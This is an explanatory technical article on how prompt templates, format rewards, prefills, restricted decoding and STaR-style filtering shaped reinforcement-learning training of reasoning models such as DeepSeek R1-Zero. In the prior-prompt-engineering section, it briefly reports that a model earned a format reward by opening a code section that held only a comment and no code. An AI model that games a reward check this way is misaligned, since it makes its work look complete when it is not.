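At about step 8,200 of the run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps. GRPO penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model, so a fixed reference would have kept pulling the policy back towards the original model. With regular replacement, the penalty only covered changes since the last copy.

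### How the template and the two rewards fit together

The template causes some samples to include the tags. The format reward can then make these samples more frequent, and the accuracy reward reinforces whatever reasoning between the tags leads to correct answers.

Suppose all 16 samples in a group have the tags and four are correct. The correct samples score 2 and the others score 1. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. The accuracy reward alone would give the same advantages, because adding a point to every sample doesn't change the differences between them. When every sample in a group has the tags, the format reward therefore no longer affects the update.

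The format reward still matters if the model begins to drop the tags. Suppose four samples are correct and tagged, eleven are wrong and tagged, and one is correct but has no tags. The untagged sample scores 1, the same as the wrong answers, and its advantage is −0.58. With the accuracy reward alone, its advantage would be positive, and the update would reinforce an answer without tags.

This account follows from the design of the run, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports no comparison run without the template or without the format reward. DeepSeek also did not publish the format rate at the start of training or a curve of the format reward. By the earlier calculation, a starting rate of even 1% would have put a tagged output in nearly every batch.

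The closest published measurement comes from Liu and colleagues, who ran DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero on 500 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. Without a template, V3-Base attempted to answer less often than any other model they tested, and DeepSeek's template made it answer more often. This result doesn't show how often it used the tags. Their version of the template also ended with an opening think tag, a prefill that DeepSeek's original did not include.

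Liu and colleagues sorted the answers into categories and found more "unformatted" answers from R1-Zero than from the base model, even though R1-Zero was trained with a format reward. They do not define the category precisely, and it may include answers that their grading program could not find in the expected place. R1-Zero's unformatted outputs were also long, averaging 7,870 characters, which gave the model more chances to break the format. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that 10,400 training steps made the format perfectly reliable.

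The template was in the prompt throughout training, so no reward depended on whether the model could produce the tags without it.

### Higher scores, longer outputs and worse instruction-following

DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. Pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The table combines DeepSeek's scores with the output lengths that Liu and colleagues measured on MATH.

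| Measure | Base model or start of run | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| Hardest level of MATH, accuracy | about 55% | about 90% |
| Average length of a correct answer | 621 characters | 4,965 characters |
| Average length of a wrong answer | 1,039 characters | 8,206 characters |
| IFEval, following instructions | 58.6 | 46.6 |

The starting scores help explain why the accuracy reward worked. If a model solves a question 55% of the time, a group of 16 samples almost always contains both right and wrong answers. Even at 15.6%, the group contains a correct answer with probability 0.93. The starting scores are averages across questions, so the model may never have solved some questions at first, but many others could provide a signal from the first step.

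DeepSeek presents the longer outputs as a sign that the model learned to spend more time on a problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO may be partly responsible. In the usual version of the algorithm, the trainer divides each sample's update by its length. A long wrong answer therefore receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which can make wrong answers longer. When they removed this division in experiments on a small model, outputs still became longer as the reward rose, but they grew less once the reward was rising more slowly.

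It is unclear how much of this applies to R1-Zero. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, although the code may have. The measured lengths also don't suggest an effect specific to wrong answers. Correct and wrong answers both became about eight times as long during training, so wrong answers stayed about 1.7 times as long as correct ones.

Despite these gains, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the switching to the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages. The rewards did not discourage it. If a sample mixes languages and reaches the right answer, the accuracy reward reinforces the whole sample, including the mixing. DeepSeek later found the same drift toward mixed languages when it trained a seven-billion-parameter model without a reward for keeping to one language.

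The drop on IFEval is more surprising. This benchmark tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output, such as writing a summary in a given file format and in fewer than four sentences. R1-Zero scored 12 points below the base model, even though it had been rewarded for using one layout throughout training. Learning that layout evidently did not make the model better at following formatting instructions in general. DeepSeek addressed these faults in DeepSeek-R1, partly by adding a supervised stage before reinforcement learning.

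### The "aha moment"

The most famous output from the run is a solution to an equation with nested square roots. Partway through the algebra, an intermediate version of the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back over its steps. DeepSeek called a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait" an "aha moment" and treated this as evidence that the model was learning on its own to reconsider its work.

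To measure the change, three experts chose ten words associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

Longer outputs could account for much of the overall rise. If the counts are not adjusted for length, a fivefold increase is about what one would expect from outputs several times longer. Length is a weaker explanation for the pattern of "wait", which was so uneven. But the largest increase in "wait" came close to step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit, which may partly explain the timing.

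Liu and colleagues found the same behaviour in a fair number of answers from DeepSeek-V3-Base, before any reinforcement learning. In one, the base model broke off a calculation about Pascal's triangle to write that it was overthinking and should try again. In another, it wrote "Aha!" before applying a trigonometric identity.

To avoid counting stray words, they searched for phrases such as "double-check" and "re-evaluate", leaving out "wait" because it produced too many false matches. A second language model then had to confirm that the answer actually reconsidered something. They counted a question if at least one of eight answers passed both tests, which makes a rare habit look common. If 5% of answers contain reflection, about a third of the questions will count. Even a rare habit, however, is enough for reinforcement learning to start from. The finding is also consistent with DeepSeek's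 graph, on which "wait" starts nearly absent but not necessarily at zero.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested the ability more directly by giving models a piece of wrong reasoning followed by the word "Wait," and letting them continue. Models could recognise and correct the error while still in pretraining. The added word works like a prefill, so the experiment shows that the models had the ability but not how often they would use it unprompted.

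*SRPO* (2025), a report on another large reinforcement learning run, also describes an increase in reflection, with little checking or backtracking early in training and progressively more later. It interprets this as the emergence of self-verification. Training could have created the behaviour or amplified one the base model already showed occasionally, and only measuring the base model can show which. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces the word "wait" through families of models, points out that recent reports of emergence, including one on a model with a trillion parameters, leave out this measurement.

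Answers with reflection were not reliably more accurate, either. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, generated 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. This doesn't show that reflection is useless, because the model may reflect more when its attempt is already going wrong, and Liu and colleagues note that reflection might have helped it explore during training.

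### What the base model had already read

DeepSeek's account of the pretraining data also weakens the claim that reasoning came from reward alone. *DeepSeek-R1* says the data included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of written reasoning. DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic data, but some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. According to the report, exposure to this data allowed the base model to generate plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then identify and improve. This explanation is very close to the sampling limit derived earlier.

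Guo, Yang and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in *Nature* in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team responded to reviewers by giving more detail on the kinds of training data and describing the model in less human terms.

DeepSeek also tried to rule out the possibility that its method depended on copied reasoning. It applied about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that a model can improve without having been trained on the outputs of dedicated reasoning models, though it doesn't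 show that a model can improve without having been trained on worked solutions, which are common in ordinary mathematical text.

### Failed attempts on smaller models

Before the R1-Zero run, DeepSeek had tried the same approach on a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their outputs grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves, and the extra text did not improve their answers. DeepSeek then moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters, and all three improved substantially.

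DeepSeek concludes that reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity, and advises using large models. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Math-7B succeeded with the same number of parameters as the dense model that failed, although it specialised in mathematics. The reported failures concern accuracy and repetition, and DeepSeek does not say whether the small models learned the tags.

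Reinforcement learning was not the most effective way to train a larger model, either. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model reached 72.6% after SFT alone on about 800,000 examples from the DeepSeek-R1 project, most of them worked solutions. SFT let the model learn from solutions that a stronger model had found instead of having to find its own.

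## The same template on different base models

DeepSeek's template suited the base model behind R1-Zero. With an almost identically worded template, another base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored close to zero on five maths benchmarks, although it scored well when given only the question. Developers pretrain their models on different text, so a template that helps one model answer can hinder another. The choice of template therefore affects how often a model earns a reward at the start of training and how large its improvement appears at the end.

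### Six base models, with and without a template

Liu and colleagues tested six base models on the same 500 MATH questions: three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, two from DeepSeek, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model the questions in DeepSeek's template with the think and answer tags (the R1 template), in Qwen's own template, and with no template. Qwen's template formats the question as a chat message and includes an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

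A second language model classified each output by whether it was an attempt to answer the question. Wrong answers counted as attempts, but irrelevant text did not. The Llama and DeepSeek models produced more attempts with a suitable template, while the Qwen2.5 models produced the most with no template.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the pretraining text for Alibaba's Qwen models contained many questions joined directly to their answers. If so, a bare question would already look like the start of a common kind of training text, and a template would make the prompt less familiar. A model trained mostly on ordinary web pages gets no such cue from a bare question, so it needs the template to show that an answer comes next.

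The choice of prompt also changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by a wide margin:

| Prompt for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average score on five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Question only | 38.2 |
| Qwen's own template | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 0.0 |

The parameters were identical in all four rows, so the model can't have lost its mathematical ability under the R1 template. It more likely wrote no answer, or put one where the grading program doesn't check. The cause hardly matters for reinforcement learning at first, because an answer the program can't find gets the same zero reward as a wrong one.

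### What happened when training started from each prompt

Liu and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with each of the three prompts. They used their variant of GRPO and gave one point for an output containing the right final answer, with no reward for format. Starting scores differed greatly between prompts, but with a suitable set of questions, all three runs ended at about 40%.

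Liu and colleagues compared four sets of training questions, ranging from 57,000 varied problems down to 2,000 exercises in basic arithmetic and algebra. With the R1 template, the model's score levelled off lower when the set was too narrow. With Qwen's template, the best result came from training on 8,000 grade-school problems, which nearly doubled the score on much harder test questions.

The results may differ because the two runs had different things to learn. With Qwen's template, the model could already solve many of the test questions, and easy problems were enough to reinforce its better habits. With the R1 template, training first had to restore abilities that the prompt had disrupted, and a narrow set of problems provided less material for that. Liu and colleagues describe this as a template destroying an ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds.

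Some of the gain that researchers credit to reinforcement learning can therefore be recovery from a bad prompt. Liu and colleagues' own finished models show how much:

| Model | Untrained, Qwen's template | Untrained, question only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.2 | 33.1 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 51.4 |

The 7B model gained 24.9 points over its untrained score with Qwen's template and 13.2 over its best untrained score. For the 1.5B model, the gains were 17.9 and 9.0. In both cases, deleting the template would have produced about half of the larger gain without any training. A fair comparison has to start from the best prompt for the untrained model, even if the developer plans to train with a different one.

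A model with a low starting score can also learn quickly. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three versions of Llama-3.2-3B with the R1 template. The original model's score rose only from 3.3 to 6.8. A version with extra pretraining on mathematical text rose from 6.0 to 14.8. They pretrained a third version further on questions joined to their answers, to imitate how they suspected Qwen had been pretrained. Its score rose from 0.1 to 20.7.

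The third version had probably learned to answer bare questions, and the R1 template interfered with that, as it had with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It still solved 0.6% of the MATH questions. At that rate, a group of 16 samples would contain a right answer to reinforce about 9% of the time, and a batch of 512 would contain one about 95% of the time. The extra pretraining had also taught the model more mathematics, so the template can't account for the whole gain.

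### The training prompt influences which habits survive

If reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already samples, then a prompt that changes the samples should also change what the model learns. Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* by training Qwen2.5-7B with five different prompts. The prompts told the model to reason, plan, write code, recall relevant knowledge, or use examples, though the last prompt deliberately contained no examples.

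Each prompt specified its own tag, such as "plan" or "code", followed by the answer tags. GRPO then trained a separate copy of the model with each prompt on about 30,000 maths problems. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for following the prompt's layout. The table gives average scores over three maths benchmarks, one coding benchmark (HumanEval+) and one science benchmark. The untrained model scored 40.6 without any of the prompts.

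| Prompt | Untrained model with the prompt | Model trained with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 39.3 | 47.0 |
| Planning | 37.9 | 45.6 |
| Code | 37.5 | 46.6 |
| Knowledge | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| Missing examples | 26.1 | 47.6 |

All five prompts lowered the untrained model's average score, as templates had done for the Qwen models in Liu and colleagues' tests. After training with each prompt, all five models beat the untrained one. In each run, the reward rose steeply over roughly the first 20 steps, which the researchers attribute to the model learning the format. This would be consistent with the base model already writing the requested tags fairly often when the prompt named them.

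Most of the apparent 21.5-point gain for the prompt about missing examples, more than twice that of any other prompt, comes from one benchmark. With this prompt, the untrained model scored zero on HumanEval+ because it wrote no code that the test program could read. On the other four benchmarks it averaged 32.6, the same as with no prompt. The prompt's real improvement over the untrained model is 7.0 points, close to the 6.4 points for the reasoning prompt. That difference is only a few questions on most of the benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about which prompt is better.

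The effect on style was clearer. The planning prompt produced the model that planned most often, and the reasoning and knowledge prompts also strengthened their target behaviours. The model trained with the planning prompt usually wrote a numbered list of steps and then carried them out. The exception was the model trained with the missing-examples prompt, which referred to examples less often than any of the others and mostly reasoned step by step. The prompt influenced what the model tried at first, but training then rewarded whatever led to right answers.

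With the code prompt, a response can earn a format reward without containing any working code. Qwen2.5-7B often solved the problem in prose and then opened a code section containing only the comment "We don't need to write any Python code since the problem is solved analytically." A program that checks for the tags accepts this because they are all present. A version that Alibaba had specialised for programming relied much more on actual code, presumably because code was already common among its samples.

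Changing the prompt also meant changing the tags and the format reward, so the experiment can't separate the instruction's effect from the reward's. This matters less to a developer who needs both anyway than to someone studying what the prompt contributes.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues ran smaller versions of the experiment on two weaker models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, which fared worse. With the planning prompt, both learned to format their answers correctly but made little or no progress on getting them right. Qwen2.5-3B scored 49.4 on MATH with no prompt and 35.2 with the planning prompt, and its score fell to zero after training. Its coding score hardly changed, so the model as a whole had not broken down.

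Such a run is unlikely to recover, because once every sample has the right layout and a wrong answer, they all earn half a point and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Training with the reasoning prompt also left Qwen2.5-3B worse than no training at all, although the researchers call that prompt robust across models. The model's average fell from 31.9 without a prompt to 24.5 after training.

Wu, Liao and colleagues (2025) used more detailed templates in *TemplateRL*. These outline how to solve a problem, and the trainer gives them to the model step by step while it generates a sample. The team built the outlines by searching for good solutions to 500 problems. Plain GRPO collapsed on Llama-3.2-3B, while training with the outlines remained stable. An outline makes a right answer more likely, which a description of tags doesn't do on its own, but finding outlines takes extra computation.

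### Strict format rewards and weaker models

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, directly with GRPO. They chose models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families as well as Qwen2.5, because most earlier attempts to reproduce R1-Zero had used Qwen models that already followed instructions well. Each model trained on about 8,000 maths problems, with eight samples per question. A right answer scored one point, and there was no format reward.

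They also matched the prompt to the model. The stronger models received Qwen's chat template, which asks for a boxed answer. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen models received only the word "Question", the problem, the word "Answer" and an instruction to think step by step. In early tests, the longer prompt made weak models write a lot of irrelevant or nonsensical text, which made training unstable. The short prompt looks much more like ordinary web text, which may be why weak base models handle it better.

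All ten models improved, with average gains of 9 to 22 points across six maths benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 10.6 to 22.0, and Qwen2.5-7B from 40.3 to 55.2. Mistral-7B rose from 5.3 to 18.6, but many of its outputs were gibberish in several languages that ran on until they hit the length limit.

In a separate test, Zeng and colleagues gave a score of −1 to any output that broke the required format, for example by leaving its answer outside a box, even if the answer was right. Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer and longer outputs without becoming more accurate, and the run collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start and did well for a while, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

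The rule can reinforce wrong answers in a weak model. Suppose that in a group of eight samples, three reach the right answer without a box, four are wrong without a box, and one is wrong inside a box. The boxed wrong answer scores 0 and the other seven samples score −1. The boxed answer's advantage is then 2.65 and each right answer's is −0.38, so the update strongly reinforces a wrong answer and makes three right ones less likely. If the program instead accepts a right answer wherever it appears, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77.

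Under DeepSeek's summed rewards, a right answer without tags scored as much as a wrong answer with them, but it scores less under the strict rule. A weak model produces many right answers without tags early in training, when it has the fewest successes to learn from.

This doesn't explain the later decline of Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely broke the format at first. The length limit may be the cause. An output that reaches the limit before the final answer has no box, so it scores −1, while a short wrong answer in a box scores 0. This scoring would discourage long attempts, and the reasoning did become shorter. Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation. They blame the strict format for restricting what the model can try, and they recommend keeping answers easy to check while giving the model some freedom in how it writes them.

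All ten models trained without a format reward got better at following instructions, gaining 3 to 9 points on IFEval, whereas R1-Zero had lost 12. These runs were much shorter than DeepSeek's and started from other models, so the format reward may not explain the difference. Still, the result shows that reinforcement learning on a base model needn't damage this skill.

The same model's starting score also varies between these studies. On the same 500 MATH problems, Zeng and colleagues measured 64.6% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B and 13.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Taveekitworachai and colleagues measured 55.6% and 5.0%. They used different prompts, and other evaluation settings may also have differed. Because the gap is about nine points for each model, comparing one study's trained model with the other's starting score could overstate or understate the gain by that much.

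### Instructions, prefills and restricted decoding

If a base model seldom writes the tags and a strict penalty does harm, the developer can make the layout easier to produce. A prefill supplies the opening tag, which a template only describes. At each position, restricted decoding excludes every token that would break the layout, so the model can't produce an invalid output. However, the model learns less of the layout when the software supplies more of it.

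This follows from the policy gradient. The log-probability of an output is a sum over its tokens, and each token that the model chose adds its own term to the update:

A · Σ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A is the sample's advantage, x is the prompt and yₜ is the token at position t. Any text the developer writes is part of the prompt and adds no term.

When the template is an instruction to use the tags, the model has to write both tags itself, so they get a gradient and the template's own words don't. If only some samples in a group have the tags, a format reward makes the tags more likely. Once every sample begins with the opening tag, the updates to that tag cancel out, because its gradient after the same prompt is the same in every sample and the advantages in a group add up to zero. (A trainer that divides each sample's update by its length leaves a small remainder.) By then the format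 is common enough for training, and reinforcement stops making it more common.

All of this concerns the probability of the tags when the template is in the prompt. If the developer later removes the template, the tags will appear only if the behavior carries over. Training may well have made the tags more likely without the template than they were before, but, as in the R1-Zero run, it never rewarded them under that condition. The simplest solution is to keep the template permanently, which makes the prompt slightly longer.

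Suppose a model writes the opening tag of the reasoning section in one output in a thousand, and in one in ten of those it completes the layout by closing the section and giving the answer properly. The format rate is then 0.0001. If the developer prefills the opening tag, the rate rises to 0.1, and a group of 16 outputs has a 0.81 probability of containing at least one complete layout for GRPO to reinforce.

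The gradient covers everything after the opening tag, including the closing tag, so training might raise the probability of completing the layout after that tag from 0.1 to nearly 1. The probability of producing the opening tag itself stays near one in a thousand, unless other changes to the shared parameters happen to move it. Without the prefill, the trained model would use the full layout about once in a thousand outputs, which is ten times as often as before training but still too rarely to be useful.

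Including the prefilled tag in the update wouldn't solve this under GRPO. Every sample for a prompt would start with the same tag, so the tag's updates would cancel out, as above. The developer can keep the prefill and have software insert the tag in the finished product before the model starts to write. Otherwise the model needs supervised training on the opening tag, or some training prompts where it has to write the tag itself. The format checker also has to read the prefill and the model's continuation together, or it will mark every output as missing the opening tag.

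**Restricted decoding.** At each position, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest. If Z is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens, the restricted probability of an allowed token a is

q(a) = π(a) / Z

Where the rules allow only one token, such as the next piece of a tag, that token has probability q = 1 whatever the model's parameters are, so the gradient of log q is zero and the token gets no update. Where the rules leave a choice, only the allowed tokens get a gradient, so training never directly makes the forbidden tokens less likely. A format reward is pointless here because every finished output already has the right layout.

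The trainer must compute its updates from q, because q is the distribution that produced the samples. This can go wrong in two ways. In the first, the sampler records restricted probabilities and the trainer uses unrestricted ones. If the allowed tokens held half of the probability at some position, the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's is 0.5 before the model has changed. GRPO treats this as a large change in the policy. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, it halves the update at that position for samples with a positive advantage and removes it for samples with a negative one.

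In the second, the sampler and trainer both use unrestricted probabilities. The ratio starts at 1 and everything looks correct, but log π equals log q + log Z, so the update contains an extra term, A · ∇ log Z. This term changes how likely the model is to follow the rules based on how good the final answer was. For example, it makes a closing tag that the software forced more likely after a solution that led to a right answer and less likely after one that led to a wrong answer, even though the model could not have produced anything else there. The model could learn to leave some of its reasoning sections open, and the developer would notice only after turning the restriction off.

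Researchers have studied the same technique in game-playing programs, where most actions are invalid at any given moment. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) shows that removing invalid actions gives a correct policy gradient when the removal is part of the probability calculation. Removing them continued to work well as the number of invalid actions grew, but penalizing them with a negative reward did not. Agents trained with the penalty sometimes struggled to find even their first reward. This resembles what happened to Llama-3.1-8B under the strict format rule, although the tasks have little else in common.

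The game-playing agents still behaved usefully after the researchers lifted the restriction. This is encouraging for the parts of an output where the model still has a choice, such as the reasoning, but it is weaker evidence for the tags. A forced tag leaves the model no choice, while an agent in a game usually has several valid moves left and learns to choose among them.

| Aid | Tokens that get a gradient | Likely result of removing the aid |
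|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the template | All of the output, including both tags | Tags remain if the habit carries over to the new prompt |
| Prefilled opening tag | Everything after the opening tag | Opening tag is about as rare as before training |
| Restricted decoding | Only tokens where the rules left a choice | Forced tags are about as rare as before training |

A developer can choose the aid based on whether the finished model must produce the format unassisted. If software will always insert the opening tag, a prefill is simple and reliable. If the model must write the tags itself, it needs some training in which the tags follow a bare question. Responses sampled with a template or a few worked examples can supply the data for that training.

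## Few-shot examples and a short supervised stage: from STaR to DeepSeek-R1

A base model that almost never writes think tags after a bare question may write them often when its prompt includes a few worked examples that use them, because it continues the patterns in its prompt. A developer can save these outputs and fine-tune the model on them with the examples removed from the prompt, so that it learns to write the tags after the question alone. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a training method, *STaR*, around a similar loop. DeepSeek prepared R1's cold-start data with a more elaborate version, mainly to make the model's reasoning easier to read.

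### Moving a format from the prompt into the model

The developer puts worked examples c before a question x and samples outputs y from the model's distribution π(y | c, x). A program discards every output that lacks the layout or has a wrong answer. For fine-tuning, the developer pairs each remaining output with the question only, so training raises log π(y | x). The opening tag is part of the output, so it gets a gradient, unlike a prefilled tag.

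The one-logit model shows how much this helps. Let p be the format rate without the examples and q the rate with them. An ordinary format reward gives an average gradient of p(1 − p), because the unaided model must produce the tagged samples itself. If the prompted model produces them instead, and each one pushes up the unaided model's logit, the average is q(1 − p). With p = 0.0001 and q = 0.5, the gradient rises from about 0.0001 to about 0.5. Filtering removes the factor q, because every output in the fine-tuning batch then has the tags, and leaves the usual SFT gradient of 1 − p.

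At these rates, a developer who wants 1,000 tagged outputs needs about 2,000 samples with the examples in the prompt and about ten million without them.

The finished model can use the format more reliably than the prompted model did, because fine-tuning pulls it towards the distribution of accepted outputs. That distribution is proportional to π(y | c, x) · R(y), where R(y) is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one. Every accepted output has the tags, so a model that matched this distribution would always use them, even though the prompted model used them only half the time. But the loop can't start if q is also close to zero, so the examples have to make acceptable outputs common enough to sample.

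OpenAI's InstructGPT, from the same year as STaR, is a well-known precedent for supervised training before reinforcement learning. Contractors wrote answers to a range of prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers before training it further with a reward model based on people's rankings of outputs. GPT-3 had been trained only to continue text, and the written answers taught it to respond to requests. STaR needs only a handful of human-written examples because the model writes nearly all of its training examples itself.

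### How STaR works

In STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", Zelikman and colleagues wanted a model to write out its reasoning, or rationale, before answering. They had large sets of questions with answers but very few rationales. For CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, they wrote rationales for only ten questions, adapting a set from earlier work.

They put these examples in front of each training question and had GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter base model, write a rationale and an answer. They fine-tuned GPT-J on the outputs with correct answers, then used the fine-tuned model to produce the next round of outputs. To avoid overfitting, they fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the new set each time. They stopped when accuracy no longer improved.

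STaR is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because STaR filters out wrong outputs and an output with zero reward adds nothing to the policy gradient. The main differences are that STaR takes several training steps on the same outputs and uses greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each position and so explores less than ordinary sampling.

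STaR therefore has the same problem with questions the model never solves. Zelikman and colleagues found that improvement stopped once the model could solve no new training questions, because its failed attempts provided no training signal.

### Questions the model fails

For those questions, they marked the correct option in the prompt and asked the model to write a rationale for it, a method they call rationalization. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked "CORRECT". If the rationale led to the marked answer, they added the rationale to the training data and deleted the hint from the question, so the model was fine-tuned as though it had written the rationale unaided.

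Deleting the hint works for the same reason as deleting worked examples. Extra text in the prompt makes a useful output likely, and fine-tuning makes that output more likely without the extra text. Here, the model samples the rationale given both the question and its answer, then is trained to produce it given the question alone.

The method helped on CommonsenseQA but made little difference on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems:

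| Method, using GPT-J | CommonsenseQA accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers without rationales | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the final model nearly matched a GPT-3 model about 30 times its size, which scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. Rationalization supplied rationales for another 8.5% of the CommonsenseQA training questions, but for only another 0.5% of those in GSM8K. Being given the answer helps little if the model can't construct a solution that leads to it.

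The arithmetic experiment is closer to the problem of teaching a model to use tags. GPT-J had to add two numbers by writing out each digit and carry between scratchpad tags. With worked examples in the prompt, it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round of fine-tuning with rationalization raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of sums of one- to five-digit numbers right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without the intermediate steps.

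Without rationalization, GPT-J had to become good at adding numbers of one length before it made much progress on the next. The shorter sums helped in much the same way as the easier graphs in Prakash and Buvanesh's search task. With the hints that rationalization provides, the model could learn several lengths at once.

### Limits of filtering by the final answer

A correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, particularly on a multiple-choice test. A model that reasons soundly on 21% of five-option questions and guesses at random on the rest would score about 37%, close to GPT-J's score before training. About 43% of the outputs that passed the filter would then be lucky guesses. Zelikman and colleagues found rationales that stated facts related to the question without justifying the answer.

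As an alternative to hints, the researchers tried generating more outputs at higher temperatures. This produced more correct answers that followed from wrong reasoning, and models trained on them did consistently worse than models trained with neither hints nor extra sampling. In arithmetic, the scratchpads became meaningless. A check for tags would not have caught the problem, since meaningless text can still be formatted correctly.

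The loop also has to start with a capable enough model. GPT-2, a smaller and older model than GPT-J, failed to improve this way even on arithmetic. Zelikman and colleagues conclude that the model's accuracy when prompted with the worked examples has to start above chance.

STaR didn't always remove the worked examples, either. Keeping them in the prompt during fine-tuning raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 60.9% to 68.8% without rationalization, and from 69.9% to 72.5% with it. The researchers therefore recommend keeping them for at least part of training. Leaving them out makes sampling faster, but the rationales drift further in style from the original examples.

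This is a real drawback for a developer who wants the format to appear after a bare question. Still, 60.9% is far above the 36.6% that GPT-J scored with the examples in its prompt before training, so removing them didn't undo the benefit. The comparison comes from one dataset and an old model, and it measures accuracy rather than how often the model follows a format.

### How DeepSeek made its cold-start data

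DeepSeek had a better source of examples than a prompted base model, because R1-Zero had already learned to solve hard problems and use the tags. Its outputs were difficult to read, though, and sometimes mixed languages. As *DeepSeek-R1* describes, the company turned them into training data through a combination of sampling, automatic checks and human editing:

1. DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied reasoning prompts.
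2. R1-Zero generated several solutions to each at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged.
3. Programs kept the solutions with correct final answers and removed those with repetition or mixed languages.
4. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style.
5. A language model received these rewritten solutions as examples and rewrote more in the same style.
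6. Annotators checked the results again.

DeepSeek-V3, the version of the base model that DeepSeek had trained to follow instructions, helped with the rewriting. DeepSeek asked it to translate the reasoning into the language of the question. R1-Zero usually ended with only a final answer, so V3 also wrote a short solution to go after the reasoning. DeepSeek told it to show the key steps, put the answer in a box, and add no steps or conclusions that were not in R1-Zero's reasoning.

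Checking the programming solutions took extra work because DeepSeek had to create its own test cases. It collected 7,655 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, two competition websites that don't publish theirs. An older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new tests. DeepSeek discarded any test that a known correct program failed, then chose tests that exposed errors in known faulty programs.

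For very simple questions, DeepSeek gave V3 a few-shot prompt with two worked examples, 5 + 4 and 1 + 2. Each had three short sentences of reasoning inside think tags, followed by a neatly formatted solution with the answer in a box. V3 then answered a new question in the same style. DeepSeek said it wanted to keep these responses short and well structured. R1-Zero's correct answers to competition problems averaged nearly 5,000 characters, and a model trained only on such solutions might have written far too much about 1 + 1.

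DeepSeek then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model it had used for R1-Zero, on the finished data. It made two or three passes in batches of 128. If there were 5,000 examples, three passes would take about 117 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning.

This stage may also have removed the need for a template. During R1-Zero's training, every prompt described the tags. DeepSeek's published sample pairs from a later supervised stage contain only a question and a response that begins with a think tag. If the cold-start pairs had the same format, they taught the model to write the tags without a description.

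### Why DeepSeek added the supervised stage

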